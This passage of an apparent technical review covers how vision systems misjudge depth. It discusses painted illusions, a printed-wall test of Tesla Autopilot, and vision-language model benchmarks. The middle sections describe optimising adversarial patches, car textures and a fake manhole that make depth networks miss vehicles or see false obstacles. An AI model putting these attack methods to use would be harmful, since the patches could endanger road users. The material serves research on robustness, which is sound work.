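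More worryingly, the preferred version may also treat some real holes and bumps as flat. From the marked spot, a perfect painting of a pit has the same shape in the image as a real pit, so the retrained model can't use that shape to tell them apart. It presumably uses signs of paint, such as chalk texture, bright colours or the edge of the picture, or it has learned that an elaborate pit in a pavement is usually art. Neither would help with a real pothole that looks like a painting. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the model on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps.

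They also describe two kinds of failure. The first is a painted cube that seems to stick out strongly, which they attribute to a lack of similar examples in training. The second is a photorealistic scene seen from a distance, which shows few signs of paint. A photograph of a road, printed on a wall and seen by an approaching car, would be an example of the second.

### A wall printed with the road

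In March 2025, Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer with a popular YouTube channel, put up a styrofoam wall across the full width of a road and covered it with a picture of the road and landscape behind it. He drove a Tesla Model Y towards it at 40 miles an hour with Autopilot on (Glon, 2025, *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test*). Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, relies on cameras in this car. The Tesla crashed through the wall in full daylight. A Lexus prototype with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses, stopped in front of it.

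Rober also ran tests with mannequins. Autopilot stopped for one standing in the road and for one that ran into the road, but not for one in artificial fog or rain. The Lexus stopped each time.

According to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*, Rober explains the result by saying that lidar detects a wall but not the image on it. The physics is correct, because the pulses return from the styrofoam at the same time whatever is printed on it, although the ink can affect how much light is reflected. He also says that people would notice small inconsistencies in the picture and brake, which seems likely, but there is no sign that he tested any drivers.

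Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* reports several objections from Tesla's supporters. Rober's video is called *Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?*, but he used Autopilot, not the more advanced system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* calls the results "arguably flawed" partly for this reason. The objection is fair in that the test can't show how Tesla's best software of the time would have behaved, but Autopilot was in use on public roads.

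Another YouTuber, Kevin Paffrath, argued that Rober had switched Autopilot off just before the impact. Rober then published unedited footage in which Autopilot disengages 17 frames before the car hits the wall, and said his feet were not on the pedals. At 30 frames a second, 17 frames last just over half a second, in which the car, at 40 miles an hour, travels about 10 metres. Even with hard braking, a car needs about 20 metres to stop from that speed. So if the footage ran at normal speed, Autopilot had already failed to brake in time before it disengaged, whatever made it disengage.

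Paffrath also alleged that Luminar, which equipped the Lexus, had paid Rober, but Tangermann reports no evidence of this. The Tesla hit the wall whether or not Luminar paid him, though a payment would be a reason to ask how many runs the video left out.

The weakest part of the test is its design. Rober compared one Tesla with one Lexus, which differed in their software as well as their sensors. Singh, in *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video*, notes that the Lexus ran "some sort of basic autonomy or safety software". A car programmed to stop for anything solid would do well in this test but might stop too often in traffic to be tolerable. The coverage also doesn't mention a test with a blank wall. If Autopilot had also driven through plain white styrofoam, the crash would show a problem with wide, stationary obstacles rather than with a picture of a road.

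The OECD nevertheless counts the demonstration as an AI incident because it considers the missed obstacles a malfunction that could injure people on a real road (*Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests*, 2025).

### The repeat test

Later the same month, another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving switched on. He began with a Model Y that had Tesla's older onboard computer and ran software version 12.5.4.2, which was not quite the latest for that computer. InsideEVs reports that the car did not detect the wall in any of several attempts, so he had to brake by hand each time. Driving through the wall would have been unsafe because a truck stood behind it for support.

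Paul then drove a Cybertruck, with a newer computer and version 13 of the software, towards the wall, and it stopped by itself. The results partly support the objection about Autopilot. Full Self-Driving did not stop the older car, but a newer Tesla could stop for a printed wall without lidar.

It is unclear why the Cybertruck did better. Its cameras, computer and software all differed from the Model Y's, and Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* mentions complaints that the light had changed between the runs. A shadow or a visible edge could have exposed the wall. Alternating runs between the two vehicles would have kept a change in light from favoring one of them, and running the old and new software on the same computer would have shown whether the software mattered. The two tests already run are now a year and a half old, and Tesla keeps changing the system, so neither is a good guide to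 its current cars.

### What changes on the way to the wall

As a car drives towards a printed wall, its camera's viewpoint changes with every frame, and the picture soon no longer fits the view, just as a street painting no longer fits when a pedestrian leaves the marked spot. Suppose the print matches the real road exactly when the car is 40 metres away, and the camera is 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A point on the real road 80 metres ahead appears 1,000 × 1.5 / 80, or about 19 pixels, below the horizon. The printed copy of that point, 75 centimetres up the wall, appears in the same place.

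After the car has driven 20 metres, it is half as far from the wall, so everything on the wall appears twice as large. The printed point is now 37.5 pixels below the horizon. The real point would be 60 metres away and 25 pixels below the horizon, a third further down than before. The mismatch is greater for distant objects, since a printed mountain doubles in size while a real one would hardly change.

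| Distance to the wall | Printed road point, pixels below the horizon | Real road point | Printed mountain, width in pixels | Real mountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 18.8 | 18.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 m | 21.4 | 20.0 | 114 | 100 |
| 30 m | 25.0 | 21.4 | 133 | 100 |
| 20 m | 37.5 | 25.0 | 200 | 100 |

At 40 miles an hour, the car covers the first 10 metres in just over half a second. By then the printed mountain looks a third larger, and the car has 30 metres left and needs about 20 to stop. A program that reacts quickly would have just enough time to use this cue and brake. An earlier warning is possible, because from 60 or 80 metres away the print would not line up with the real road and hills around its edges.

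A program can use this expansion without knowing the size of anything. Dividing an object's apparent size by the rate at which that size grows gives the time until the camera reaches it, as long as the speed is constant. At 40 metres, this time is 2.2 seconds for every part of the wall. On an open road, it would be longer for more distant points and practically endless for the mountains. If the time is the same for every part of a scene, the scene is flat and directly ahead.

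A depth network that receives one image at a time can't make this calculation, even if it was trained on video. A driving system has earlier frames and could compare them. Tesla does not publish its software, so outsiders can't tell whether the older Model Y did not use the expansion, detected it too late, or gave more weight to the familiar look of a road.

The same comparison would expose a street painting. As the camera moves, every painted point shifts as a point on the pavement should, and the top edge of the painted box moves like ground 10.7 metres away. A large screen would be harder to expose, because a video could in principle shrink its mountains as fast as the approaching camera enlarges them. Two cameras could still reveal that the screen is flat, but with lenses 12 centimetres apart and the screen 40 metres away, each point shifts by 3 pixels between the two images, compared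 with 1.5 for a real point at 80 metres. A stereo program has to be accurate to about a pixel to detect that difference, whereas a lidar sensor would measure the 40 metres directly.

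## Optimised patterns: adversarial patches and vehicle textures

Unlike the printed wall, which recognisably showed a road, an adversarial patch usually depicts nothing that would explain its effect. It may look like coloured noise, a rusty stain or a manhole cover. Since 2020, researchers have moved from testing optimised patterns in edited image files to testing them with a real car on the road. It is still unclear whether the patterns work by supplying false depth cues.

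### Searching for a pattern

Most of these attacks solve a version of one problem:

choose P to maximise E[ |D(I ⊕ t(P)) − D(I)| ]

P is the pattern, I is a photograph from a large collection, and D is the estimated depth of the target, such as the rear of a car. The symbol ⊕ means pasting the pattern into the photograph, and t is a random change in its size, angle, position or brightness. E is the average over many photographs and changes.

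The search ranks patterns by their average error because a camera never records a print exactly as the computer designed it. Suppose pattern A causes an error of 30 metres in one view and none in nine others, while pattern B causes an error of 5 metres in all ten. Pattern A has the larger maximum error, but its average is 3 metres and B's is 5, so the search selects B.

The search changes only the pattern and leaves the network's parameters fixed. It relies on the network's gradients, so these are white-box attacks.

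Researchers often choose a false distance in advance, then adjust the pattern to bring the model's estimate as close to it as possible. To make a car seem far away, for instance, they push 1/D towards zero, where D is the estimated distance. They also favour printable colours and smooth patterns, because printers and cameras tend to lose abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

### Changes too small to see

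Wong, Cicek and Soatto, in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020), studied a purely digital version. Their program could alter every pixel in an image by at most 0.02, or about 5 of 255 brightness levels if their scale runs from 0 to 1. They describe the altered images as indistinguishable from the originals.

Changes this small made Monodepth2 place a whole street 10 per cent nearer or further away, missing the intended depth by less than about half a per cent on average. They could also remove a car or a pedestrian from the depth map, or replace an urban street with an open road. Moving a single category by 10 per cent while leaving the rest of the scene alone was less accurate, with an error of about 1 per cent for vehicles and 6 per cent for people and traffic signs.

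The failed attacks are more informative about depth cues than the successful ones. Mirroring the depth map from left to right worked, but it took about twice as much change to the image as moving the street. Turning the depth map upside down mostly failed, with an error of about 15 per cent even at the largest allowed change. When Wong and colleagues then gave the network upside-down photographs without any attack, it still placed the sky, now at the bottom, nearer than the road at the top.

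This resembles the reliance on vertical position that van Dijk and de Croon found. A network trained on indoor photographs, however, produced the upside-down depth map more easily than the mirrored one. The regular layout of street scenes in the training set probably explains the difference.

Changing only the pixels inside the outline of a pedestrian or cyclist removed some people completely from the depth map but left parts of others. Changing only the pixels outside the outline also removed part of the person, so Wong and colleagues ask whether a billboard could make a car disappear, though they did not test one.

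They considered the practical danger small because each image needed its own calculation, which took about 12 seconds, and changes designed for one network did not work on another.

### From printed patches to painted cars

A printed patch has to work in many scenes without being recalculated for each one. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020), Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues were apparently the first to print a patch that misled depth networks in front of a real camera. They designed patches to look 3 or 150 metres away and tested them on two networks trained on KITTI.

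One network, by Guo and colleagues, gave the wrong depths that the patch was designed to produce, even when the experimenters tilted it by 15 degrees. The other, by Lee and colleagues, was more resistant. A patch meant to look 150 metres away had almost no effect near the bottom of the picture but worked better near the top. Yamanaka and colleagues suggest that this network's estimates depend closely on vertical position. They show depth maps but give no average errors, so it is hard to judge how effective the patches were.

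Their patches changed the estimated depth only in and around the printed area. In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022), Cheng, Liang and colleagues instead optimised the depth error over the whole target object. Their program also searched for the most effective position on the object and made the pattern look like rust or dirt.

In simulation, a patch covering a ninth of the rear of a car 7 metres away changed the car's estimated depth by an average of 16.8 metres for Monodepth2, 15.2 for DepthHints and 6.3 for ManyDepth. Averaging over random transformations during the patch's optimisation made it about 41 per cent more effective.

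Cheng and colleagues then put a patch on a real car and filmed it on three driving routes. The mean depth error was 7.77 metres with the patch and 0.64 metres without it. A 3D object detector found the car in 90.7 per cent of 1,291 frames without the patch, but in 5.2 per cent of 1,278 frames with it. The detector used 3D points calculated from the depth map, so its failures show the effect of wrong depth. In the *π-Jack* tests, the vehicle detectors took photographs as input, so it was unclear whether wrong depth caused their failures.

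This is the best physical evidence for any of the patches and textures here, but it lacks a comparison with an ordinary rusty-looking sticker of the same size. That comparison would have shown how much of the error came from optimising the pattern and how much from putting an unfamiliar object on the car.

A flat patch on the back of a car also has little effect from the side. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* introduces 3D2Fool, which covers the whole vehicle by repeating a small optimised tile across the bodywork. The same design can therefore go on cars, buses or even pedestrians. The table below gives the mean depth error in metres in the CARLA driving simulator.

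| Network | Random colours | 3D2Fool texture |
|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 3.07 | 12.75 |
| DepthHints | 2.83 | 10.31 |
| ManyDepth | 1.09 | 6.78 |
| RobustDepth | 0.24 | 2.24 |

Unlike the road test, this test included random colours for comparison, which showed that the search causes most of the error. Monodepth2's error exceeded 20 metres when the car was viewed from the side. It generally shrank once the car was more than about 9 metres away.

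In Zheng and colleagues' tests on Monodepth2, the texture caused depth errors of more than 10 metres in only about half of the car's pixels. This falls short of their claim that the texture makes the car vanish completely from the depth map.

They also report errors of over 10 metres in the real world, but they photographed scale models. Their Tesla was a twenty-fourth of the real size, or about 20 centimetres long. Half a metre from a phone, it looks as big as a full-sized car 12 metres away, so the reported error refers to the network's estimated distances, not to physical distances in the test. The test shows that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but not how well it would work on a full-sized car in traffic.

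In 2025, Chen and colleagues generated objects instead of printing patterns on the target. They argue that patches have unnatural textures and sharp borders, which a program could detect and filter out. To make their objects, they used the depth network's gradients to steer an image generator. At each step, a correction keeps the image close to what the generator would normally produce.

None of the patches or vehicle textures above targeted a depth foundation model. The earlier results for generated objects and projected light suggest that such models are not immune, but they don't show how well a printed patch would work on one.

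### How far the numbers can be compared

*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that optimises a patch's outline as well as its colours and position. The researchers also tested earlier patches, including APARATE, alongside their own. Each patch covered about a ninth of the car. Without a patch, Monodepth2 estimated the car's distance at roughly 7 metres.

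| Patch | Mean depth error in metres |
|---|---|
| Yamanaka and colleagues | 1.45 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 7.19 |
| APARATE | 16.68 |
| Zhao and colleagues, optimised only for depth on the patch | 7.34 |
| Zhao and colleagues, position and shape not optimised | 16.53 |
| Zhao and colleagues, full method | 19.18 |

The abstract gives an error of 18 metres for the full method, enough to make a car 7 metres away seem about 25 metres away.

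The shape hardly mattered. Rectangles and other quadrilaterals both reached 19.18 metres, and circles 19.27. Including the rest of the car in the objective accounts for most of the improvement. Shape mattered slightly more when the goal was to blend the car into the background, with rectangles reaching 9.54 metres and the other two shapes about 11.7.

The comparison with earlier work is less convincing. Zhao and colleagues used the published patch by Yamanaka's group without optimising it for Monodepth2, so its low score mainly shows that it transfers badly. The method of Cheng's group scored 7.19 metres in Zhao's tests but 16.84 in that group's own tests on the same network. In the 3D2Fool experiments, which spread each pattern over a whole car, Yamanaka's method did slightly better than Cheng's (6.14 metres compared with 5.62). The car, scenes and distances evidently affect the result as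 much as the method does.

Claims about the affected area are also hard to compare because the thresholds differ. Zhao and colleagues report that their patch affected over 98 per cent of the car, but they counted a pixel as affected if its depth-map value changed by as little as 0.01. The threshold for 3D2Fool was 10 metres.

In physical tests with a car 7 metres from the camera, the errors exceeded 7 metres. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that strong light, rain and snow weaken the patch because the camera then captures less of its detail.

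### Patches on the road

A patch on the road could work differently from one on a car, because a network that estimates distance from ground contact relies on locating the boundary between the road and an object. In *Adversarial Manhole*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) designed a patch that looks like a manhole cover and makes the road seem to contain a nearby obstacle. It also misleads a second network that labels each pixel with a category such as road, vehicle or building. They tested it only in the CARLA simulator, with a camera 1 metre above the road.

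The patch changed Monodepth2's estimate of its distance by an average of 43 per cent. A plain manhole cover and a random pattern each changed it by 3 per cent, and an artistic manhole cover by 4 per cent. The disguise made the patch slightly less effective. When Suryanto and colleagues stopped requiring the patch to resemble a real manhole cover, the error rose from 42 to 49 per cent in a test with random changes in lighting.

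For a patch 2.4 metres away, a 43 per cent error means that the network places it about 1.4 metres away. The estimated point lies on the same line of sight as the patch, so if the camera is 1 metre above the road, the point is 43 centimetres above it, roughly the height of a large box.

The error also spread beyond the patch to an area more than twice its size, reaching down to the bottom of the image. This fits a false obstacle standing on the ground. If an upright object 1.4 metres away hid the patch, its base would appear lower in the image than the patch, and everything between the two would belong to the object. An error that leaked into neighbouring pixels might be expected to spread upwards and sideways too.

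This is only an inference from the shape of the error. Putting the same pattern on a wall would help test it, because an effect that depends on the ground plane should weaken there. Chen and colleagues say ground patches exploit the networks' reliance on road geometry. *Beware of Road Markings* (2024) presents another road-surface patch.

In a simulated approach, the manhole began to affect the depth map only at 2.4 metres, a distance a car covers in about a fifth of a second at 25 miles an hour. The car could not stop before the patch, but the false obstacle might still make it brake suddenly, which could be dangerous if another car followed closely.

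### False cues or unrelated sensitivities

If optimised patterns don't supply false cues, they must exploit sensitivities in the network that are unrelated to any cue. The invisible changes made by Wong and colleagues are strong evidence of such sensitivities. Altering every pixel by a few brightness levels doesn't move the horizon or change the outlines or the size of any car, yet it can shift the estimated distance of a whole street by 30 per cent. The network must be responding to something that a person would not recognise as a cue.

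The poor transfer between networks supports the same conclusion. Changes designed for Monodepth2 did not work reliably even on its predecessor, Monodepth, which has a similar design and training method. Yamanaka and colleagues found that two patches could look alike to people while only one misled Guo's network. In *π-Jack*, by contrast, scenes of ordinary objects arranged to mislead Monodepth2 kept much of their effect on two other networks. A false cue that several networks use should transfer roughly this well.

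Some weaknesses are shared between networks, however. Wong and colleagues optimised one set of changes for both Monodepth networks together, and it worked as well on each network as changes optimised for that network alone. Yamanaka and colleagues also made patches that affected both networks they targeted. These weaknesses are therefore not simply random flaws in individual networks, although similar training data could explain why several networks have them.

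Tests by Cheng's group make it unlikely that patches on cars work by creating a false perspective cue. The group used each car's apparent size to calculate how high in the scene to paste it, so that smaller cars appeared closer to the horizon. The car's size and ground-contact point therefore both matched its true distance, and the patch overrode these cues.

Cheng and colleagues tested the patch in nine fixed positions on the car's rear, and the error on Monodepth2 ranged from 3.2 to 15.0 metres. The strongest position was the centre, if they numbered the positions row by row. A pattern that worked by imitating or hiding the car's contact with the road should do best along the bottom edge, so this result does not suggest a false contact point either.

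Yet the depth cues limit what the patterns can do. The network that Wong's group attacked resisted attempts to make it predict an upside-down street, and the network by Lee and colleagues resisted attempts to make a patch low in the picture look distant. Wong's group also found that the changes needed to alter a street's predicted depth were concentrated along the edges of objects and on the road, where a network would detect outlines and ground contact.

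Yamanaka and colleagues mapped which parts of the image contributed to Guo's network's depth estimate for one region. A wide area around the region contributed until a patch was added, after which the contribution came mainly from the patch. The patch may therefore work partly by overriding the cues that the surroundings normally provide. Like the saliency maps in *π-Jack*, these maps show which parts of the image matter but not why.

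On balance, sensitivities explain the invisible changes and most of the results for patches on cars better than false cues do. The two explanations can overlap, because a pattern that doesn't look like an edge or a shadow to a person could still trigger the internal features that normally respond to one. The manhole is the most likely example of a false cue, since its effect has the shape of an obstacle on the ground.

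The papers on patches and vehicle textures report no tests of how far away the patterned surfaces look to people. Such tests could help to show whether the patterns work through conventional depth cues. Most viewers would presumably see a rusty patch on a car as part of the car. If they still saw no change in depth when viewing only the patch and its immediate surroundings with one eye, a conventional cue would be an unlikely explanation for the patch's effect on machine vision.

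### Filters and retraining

The simplest defence is to filter the image before the network receives it. Cheng and colleagues tried compressing the image, reducing the number of colours, adding noise, passing it through a network that reconstructs images, and applying a median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Their patch still caused errors of over 5 metres with every method except the blur, which weakened the attack but also made the estimates for unaltered cars much worse. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem with the blur, and their patch mostly caused errors above 10 metres with the other filters they tried.

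Adversarial training changes the network instead. In a later paper, Cheng's group hardened a self-supervised depth network, which learns without measured depth, by training it on attacked images. Zhao and colleagues' patch had less effect on a network hardened this way than on the original, but the hardened network also made considerable errors on an ordinary car. They show this with example depth maps and give no error figures, so it remains unclear whether the defence is worth the lost accuracy. In *π-Jack*, adversarial training reduced the effect of ordinary objects by less than a quarter.

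RobustDepth may offer a less demanding approach. Its developers trained it on simulated bad weather, not on attacks, yet the 3D2Fool texture caused an error of only 2.24 metres, less than a fifth of the error on Monodepth2. Random colours also had little effect. Training a network to ignore rain and fog apparently makes it less sensitive to unfamiliar patterns too. But Zheng and colleagues tested only one such network, so its design or training images could account for part of the difference.

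### A texture for two cameras

A second camera should be a strong defence, because a pattern printed on a car shifts between the two photographs by the same amount as the car. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that varied the shape of patches, say that stereo defeats most attacks designed for a single camera. In their comparison, the 3D2Fool texture did not work against stereo.

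But stereo relies on its own assumption that each point in one photograph has a single good match in the other. A wall of identical tiles violates this assumption. If the true shift is 40 pixels and the tiles repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 30 and 50 pixels match almost as well. With the stereo camera described in the section on flat pictures, those shifts would place a wall 3 metres away at 4 or 2.4 metres. Modern stereo programs are also neural networks, so an optimised pattern might mislead them even without repetition.

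Zhao, Huai and colleagues optimised a texture for the whole surface of a car. Their method calculates the car's appearance separately for each camera. Some earlier attacks on stereo vision pasted a flat patch into both photographs and shifted it sideways, which does not match how a patch on a real car would look from two positions.

The new texture is also designed to give each part of the car the depth of the background beside it, so that the lower part blends into the nearby road and the upper part into the more distant scene. Most single-camera attacks are designed to make the car seem infinitely far away, but this leaves a car-shaped hole in the depth map, which still shows that something is there.

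The texture scored between 0.62 and 0.76 for system-level errors across five stereo programs. Two earlier stereo attacks scored between 0.04 and 0.17, while an ordinary car and one with a random texture scored 0. The texture's lowest score, 0.62, was for RAFT-Stereo, which handled flat paintings well in the tests by Yao and colleagues. A texture optimised against a stereo program can thus hide a car from it even when paintings that fool people leave the program largely unaffected.

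## Vision-language models when picture and scene disagree

A vision-language model may answer spatial questions, such as whether a box will fit through a doorway, without estimating any distance. Ordinary photographs seldom reveal this, because the object that looks taller usually is taller. Researchers have therefore built scenes in which the picture suggests an answer that is wrong for the real layout. They designed these scenes as diagnostic tests rather than attacks, and did not optimise them to make a particular model fail.

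### A cube that looks too wide

In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) rendered groups of four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor. In one scene, a pink cube has to pass between a purple cylinder and an orange sphere. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60. On the floor, the cube measures 1.12 units and the gap 1.85, so the cube fits easily. One unit of width takes up about 118 pixels on the cube but only 32 across the gap, because the gap is further from the camera and foreshortened by its slant.

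Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube does not fit when shown only the picture. When Dan added an overhead scale map of the scene, all three answered that it does.

The full test has five kinds of statement, each with a cue that a model could read straight off the picture.

| Statement | Picture cue |
|---|---|
| A is closer to the camera than B | A covers more pixels |
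| A is taller than B | A is taller in pixels |
| A touches B | Their visible parts come within 3 pixels of each other |
| C is between A and B | The centres of their visible parts are roughly in line |
| A fits between B and C | The gap is wider in pixels than A |

Dan balanced the statements so that the cue gives the right answer for exactly half of each kind. A model that only read the cue would therefore score 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. The main measure is

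shortcut gap = accuracy where the cue is right − accuracy where the cue is wrong

On 600 statements of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96.0 per cent of the time on the half where the cue was right and 61.0 per cent on the half where the cue was wrong, a gap of 35 points. The gap would be 100 points for a model that always followed the cue and about zero for one whose errors were unrelated to it. GPT-5.5 agreed with the cue on 96 per cent of the first half and 39 per cent of the second, or 67.5 per cent overall.

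| Model | Cue right, % | Cue wrong, % | Gap, points | Gap for "fits" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3 | 75.0 | +21.3 | +32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 61.0 | +35.0 | +65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94.0 | 69.3 | +24.7 | +45 |

The gaps ranged from 18 to 37 points across three levels of difficulty. But a model with unbiased, slightly noisy estimates would also show a gap if the statements with a misleading cue were harder for some other reason. This is a problem for two of the relations. Whenever two objects touch and the cue suggests they don't, a third object hides the place where they meet, so the picture may not show whether they touch. False statements about "between" have a similar problem, because the ones with a misleading cue are mostly closer to being true. Leaving out both relations reduces the gaps to 7–29 points.

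The result for "fits" is more secure. Dan adjusted for clutter, occlusion, camera angle and how close each case was to the limit, and gaps of 24, 56 and 29 points remained for the three models at medium difficulty.

### Correcting for distance

A program can compare widths at different distances without measuring the distances. For a level camera, combining the projection equation with the contact-point formula gives

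true width = camera height × width in pixels / pixels below the horizon

The camera height is the same for everything in the picture, so it cancels out of any comparison. If a box is 120 pixels wide and stands 400 pixels below the horizon, its ratio is 0.30. A gap 60 pixels wide and 150 pixels below the horizon has a ratio of 0.40, so the box fits through it.

Dan ran a simple program that scales widths in this way. When an object looked narrower than the gap but was actually too wide to fit, the program was right 87 to 97 per cent of the time. Opus 5.5 was right 80 to 87 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 47 to 50 per cent, and Gemini 33 to 63 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apparently often compare sizes in the picture without correcting for distance.

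The opposite case, where an object looks too wide for a gap but fits, usually involves a gap that runs along the line of sight. Such a gap is also foreshortened, so correcting for distance is not enough, and the program was right at most 17 per cent of the time. Opus 5.5 scored 50 to 73 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 10 to 27 per cent. This case accounted for most of Opus 5.5's errors on "fits".

### The same scene as numbers

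The models can reason about gaps and contacts when they are given the objects' positions. Dan gave them the objects' coordinates on the floor and the exact definition of each relation, without a picture, and they answered 99 to 100 per cent of the statements correctly. The definitions alone can't explain this result, because adding them to the picture narrowed the accuracy gap by only 3 to 7 points.

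Dan also supplied exact pixel measurements and each object's depth alongside the picture. A conventional program can solve 97 per cent of the "fits" statements from those numbers. With them, the models' gaps for "fits" fell from 32, 65 and 45 points to 10, 17 and 20, so most of this failure comes from extracting measurements and depths from the picture rather than from the arithmetic.

The errors on "between" mostly remained. When the models received the points where objects meet the ground and an exact rule about angles, they applied the rule to angles in the picture instead of those on the floor. They also used "between" more loosely than Dan's definition allows.

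The models seem to place objects from the picture itself by the middle of their visible area. In the easy scenes, a program that used only each object's lowest visible point solved 98 per cent of the "between" statements with a misleading cue, but the models still had gaps of 42 to 47 points. They apparently make little use here of where objects touch the ground, the cue that driving networks relied on when van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street images.

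All of these results come from models on a low reasoning setting. On a high setting, the overall gap shrank by 5 to 10 points and the gap for "fits" by 15 to 22. Opus 5.5's gap for "fits" fell from 32 points to 10. GPT-5.5's accuracy on "fits" statements with a misleading cue rose from 33 to 57 per cent, so its worse-than-chance result holds only for the low setting. Each gap for a single relation is based on 120 statements, so it is uncertain by about 15 points either way.

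### Maps drawn from the picture

Dan also asked the models to give every object's position as seen from above. A model that copied positions from the picture would produce a squashed map. If the camera looks down at 37 degrees, distances running away from the camera shrink to about 0.60 (sin 37°) of their proper length relative to widths.

The constancy index measures how much of this compression a map undoes. If m is the depth-to-width ratio of the model's map relative to the true one, and c is the same ratio for a plain copy of the picture, the index is

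ln(m/c) / ln(1/c)

This measure is 0 for a copy and 1 for a correct map. In the medium scenes, a copy keeps 0.61 of the true ratio and Opus 5.5's maps keep 0.83, so the measure is ln(1.36)/ln(1.64), or 0.62. The table below shows medians over individual scenes, which differ slightly from this calculation. The camera is much lower in the hard scenes, so a copy keeps only 0.30 of the true ratio.

| Model | Index, medium scenes | Index, hard scenes |
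|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

GPT-5.5's maps of the medium scenes are about as squashed as the picture. All three models still mostly put the objects in the right depth order. In one scene, a sphere 1.67 units wide would fit through a 2.10-unit gap, but in every model's map the gap is too small for the sphere.

The squashed maps may not cause the wrong answers. On "fits" statements with a misleading cue, whether a model's map gave the right answer was only weakly related to whether the model answered correctly. Dan accepts that the maps and the answers may be two separate outputs that both depend on the picture.

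People also correct only partly when they judge a slanted object's shape. Their answers fall between its shape in the image and its real shape, which Thouless called phenomenal regression in 1931. Dan estimates a human index of about 0.5, close to Opus 5.5's, from a later experiment in which people used one eye to judge objects on the ground.

That comparison is loose, because the people viewed real scenes and nobody has tested people on Dan's pictures. But it still affects how to interpret a shortcut gap. Someone who corrects halfway would also make more mistakes when the picture misleads, so a positive gap does not show that a model ignores the scene.

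### Ordinary photographs

Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Far Looks Up* that vision-language models tend to treat whichever object is higher in the picture as further away. This is correct for objects standing on the same level ground. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a benchmark of real-world images, the further object was higher in 80.9 per cent of the depth questions and lower in 10.7 per cent, with the rest too close to call. A version of Qwen2.5-VL given extra training on two million spatial examples was right on 60.9 per cent of the questions where the further object was higher and 24.0 per cent of those where it was lower.

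Min and colleagues then rendered a tunnel with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling. On the ceiling, nearer objects appear higher, so the rule that higher objects are further away fails. Throughout the tunnel, however, objects further along it appear closer to the vanishing point. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.78 where height was a good guide and 0.36 where it was not. For the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, the figures were 0.95 and 0.88.

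Dan ran a similar check on CV-Bench, another benchmark with photographs. In one of its tasks, the model must pick which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. The object lower in the picture is the right answer for 85.3 per cent of the 600 images, which leaves 88 exceptions. Accuracy was lower on the exceptions by 10 points for Opus 5.5, 18 for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Gemini. Based on the error counts, the models still answered most of the exceptions correctly, about 90 per cent for Opus 5.5, 80 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 77 per cent for Gemini.

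The models did worse when asked which of two objects was closer to a third. The object that looks closer really is closer in 80.2 per cent of these images. On the 119 exceptions, GPT-5.5 chose the wrong object 48 per cent of the time. Its gap was 48 points, compared with 28 for Gemini and 19 for Opus 5.5. The exceptions may also be harder for unrelated reasons, so Dan treats the photographic gaps as upper limits.

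In a small rendered test with objects on pedestals, the three models got 16, 16 and 15 of 16 answers right when height in the picture was misleading. They may therefore make mistakes mainly where a photograph doesn't clearly show what the objects are standing on.

### Depth that a probe can read

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen looked for the source of such errors inside the models. They asked eleven models from five families which of two objects was nearer. In their rendered size conflicts, the nearer object looked smaller, and both objects were at the same height in the picture. In the vertical conflicts, the nearer object was higher in the picture, and both looked the same size.

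| Model | Both cues right, % | Size conflict, % | Vertical conflict, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2 | 34.6 | 45.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 |

The vertical conflict lowered accuracy more than the size conflict did in eight of the eleven models. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B followed the misleading height almost every time. Qwen3-VL-8B did less badly, scoring 42.8 per cent, which is close to chance.

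The size results seem to contradict Dan, who found no sign that models judge closeness by the area an object covers. But in Dan's scenes the lower object was always the nearer one, so models could judge closeness by height alone. They may use size mainly when height doesn't show which object is nearer.

Zou and Marttinen then fitted a probe, as Zhang and colleagues did for the slant of polka-dot surfaces. For each object, the probe averages the model's lists of numbers for the parts of the picture that the object covers. It subtracts one average from the other, multiplies each number in the result by a fitted weight, and adds up the products. A positive total means the first object is nearer, and a negative total means the second is.

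If each list had only two numbers, object A's might be (3, 1) and object B's (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). With weights of (0.8, 0.6), the total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1.0, so the probe classifies A as nearer. The real lists have thousands of numbers. Zou and Marttinen fitted the weights on scenes in which neither size nor height predicted depth, so the probe could not succeed by learning either cue alone.

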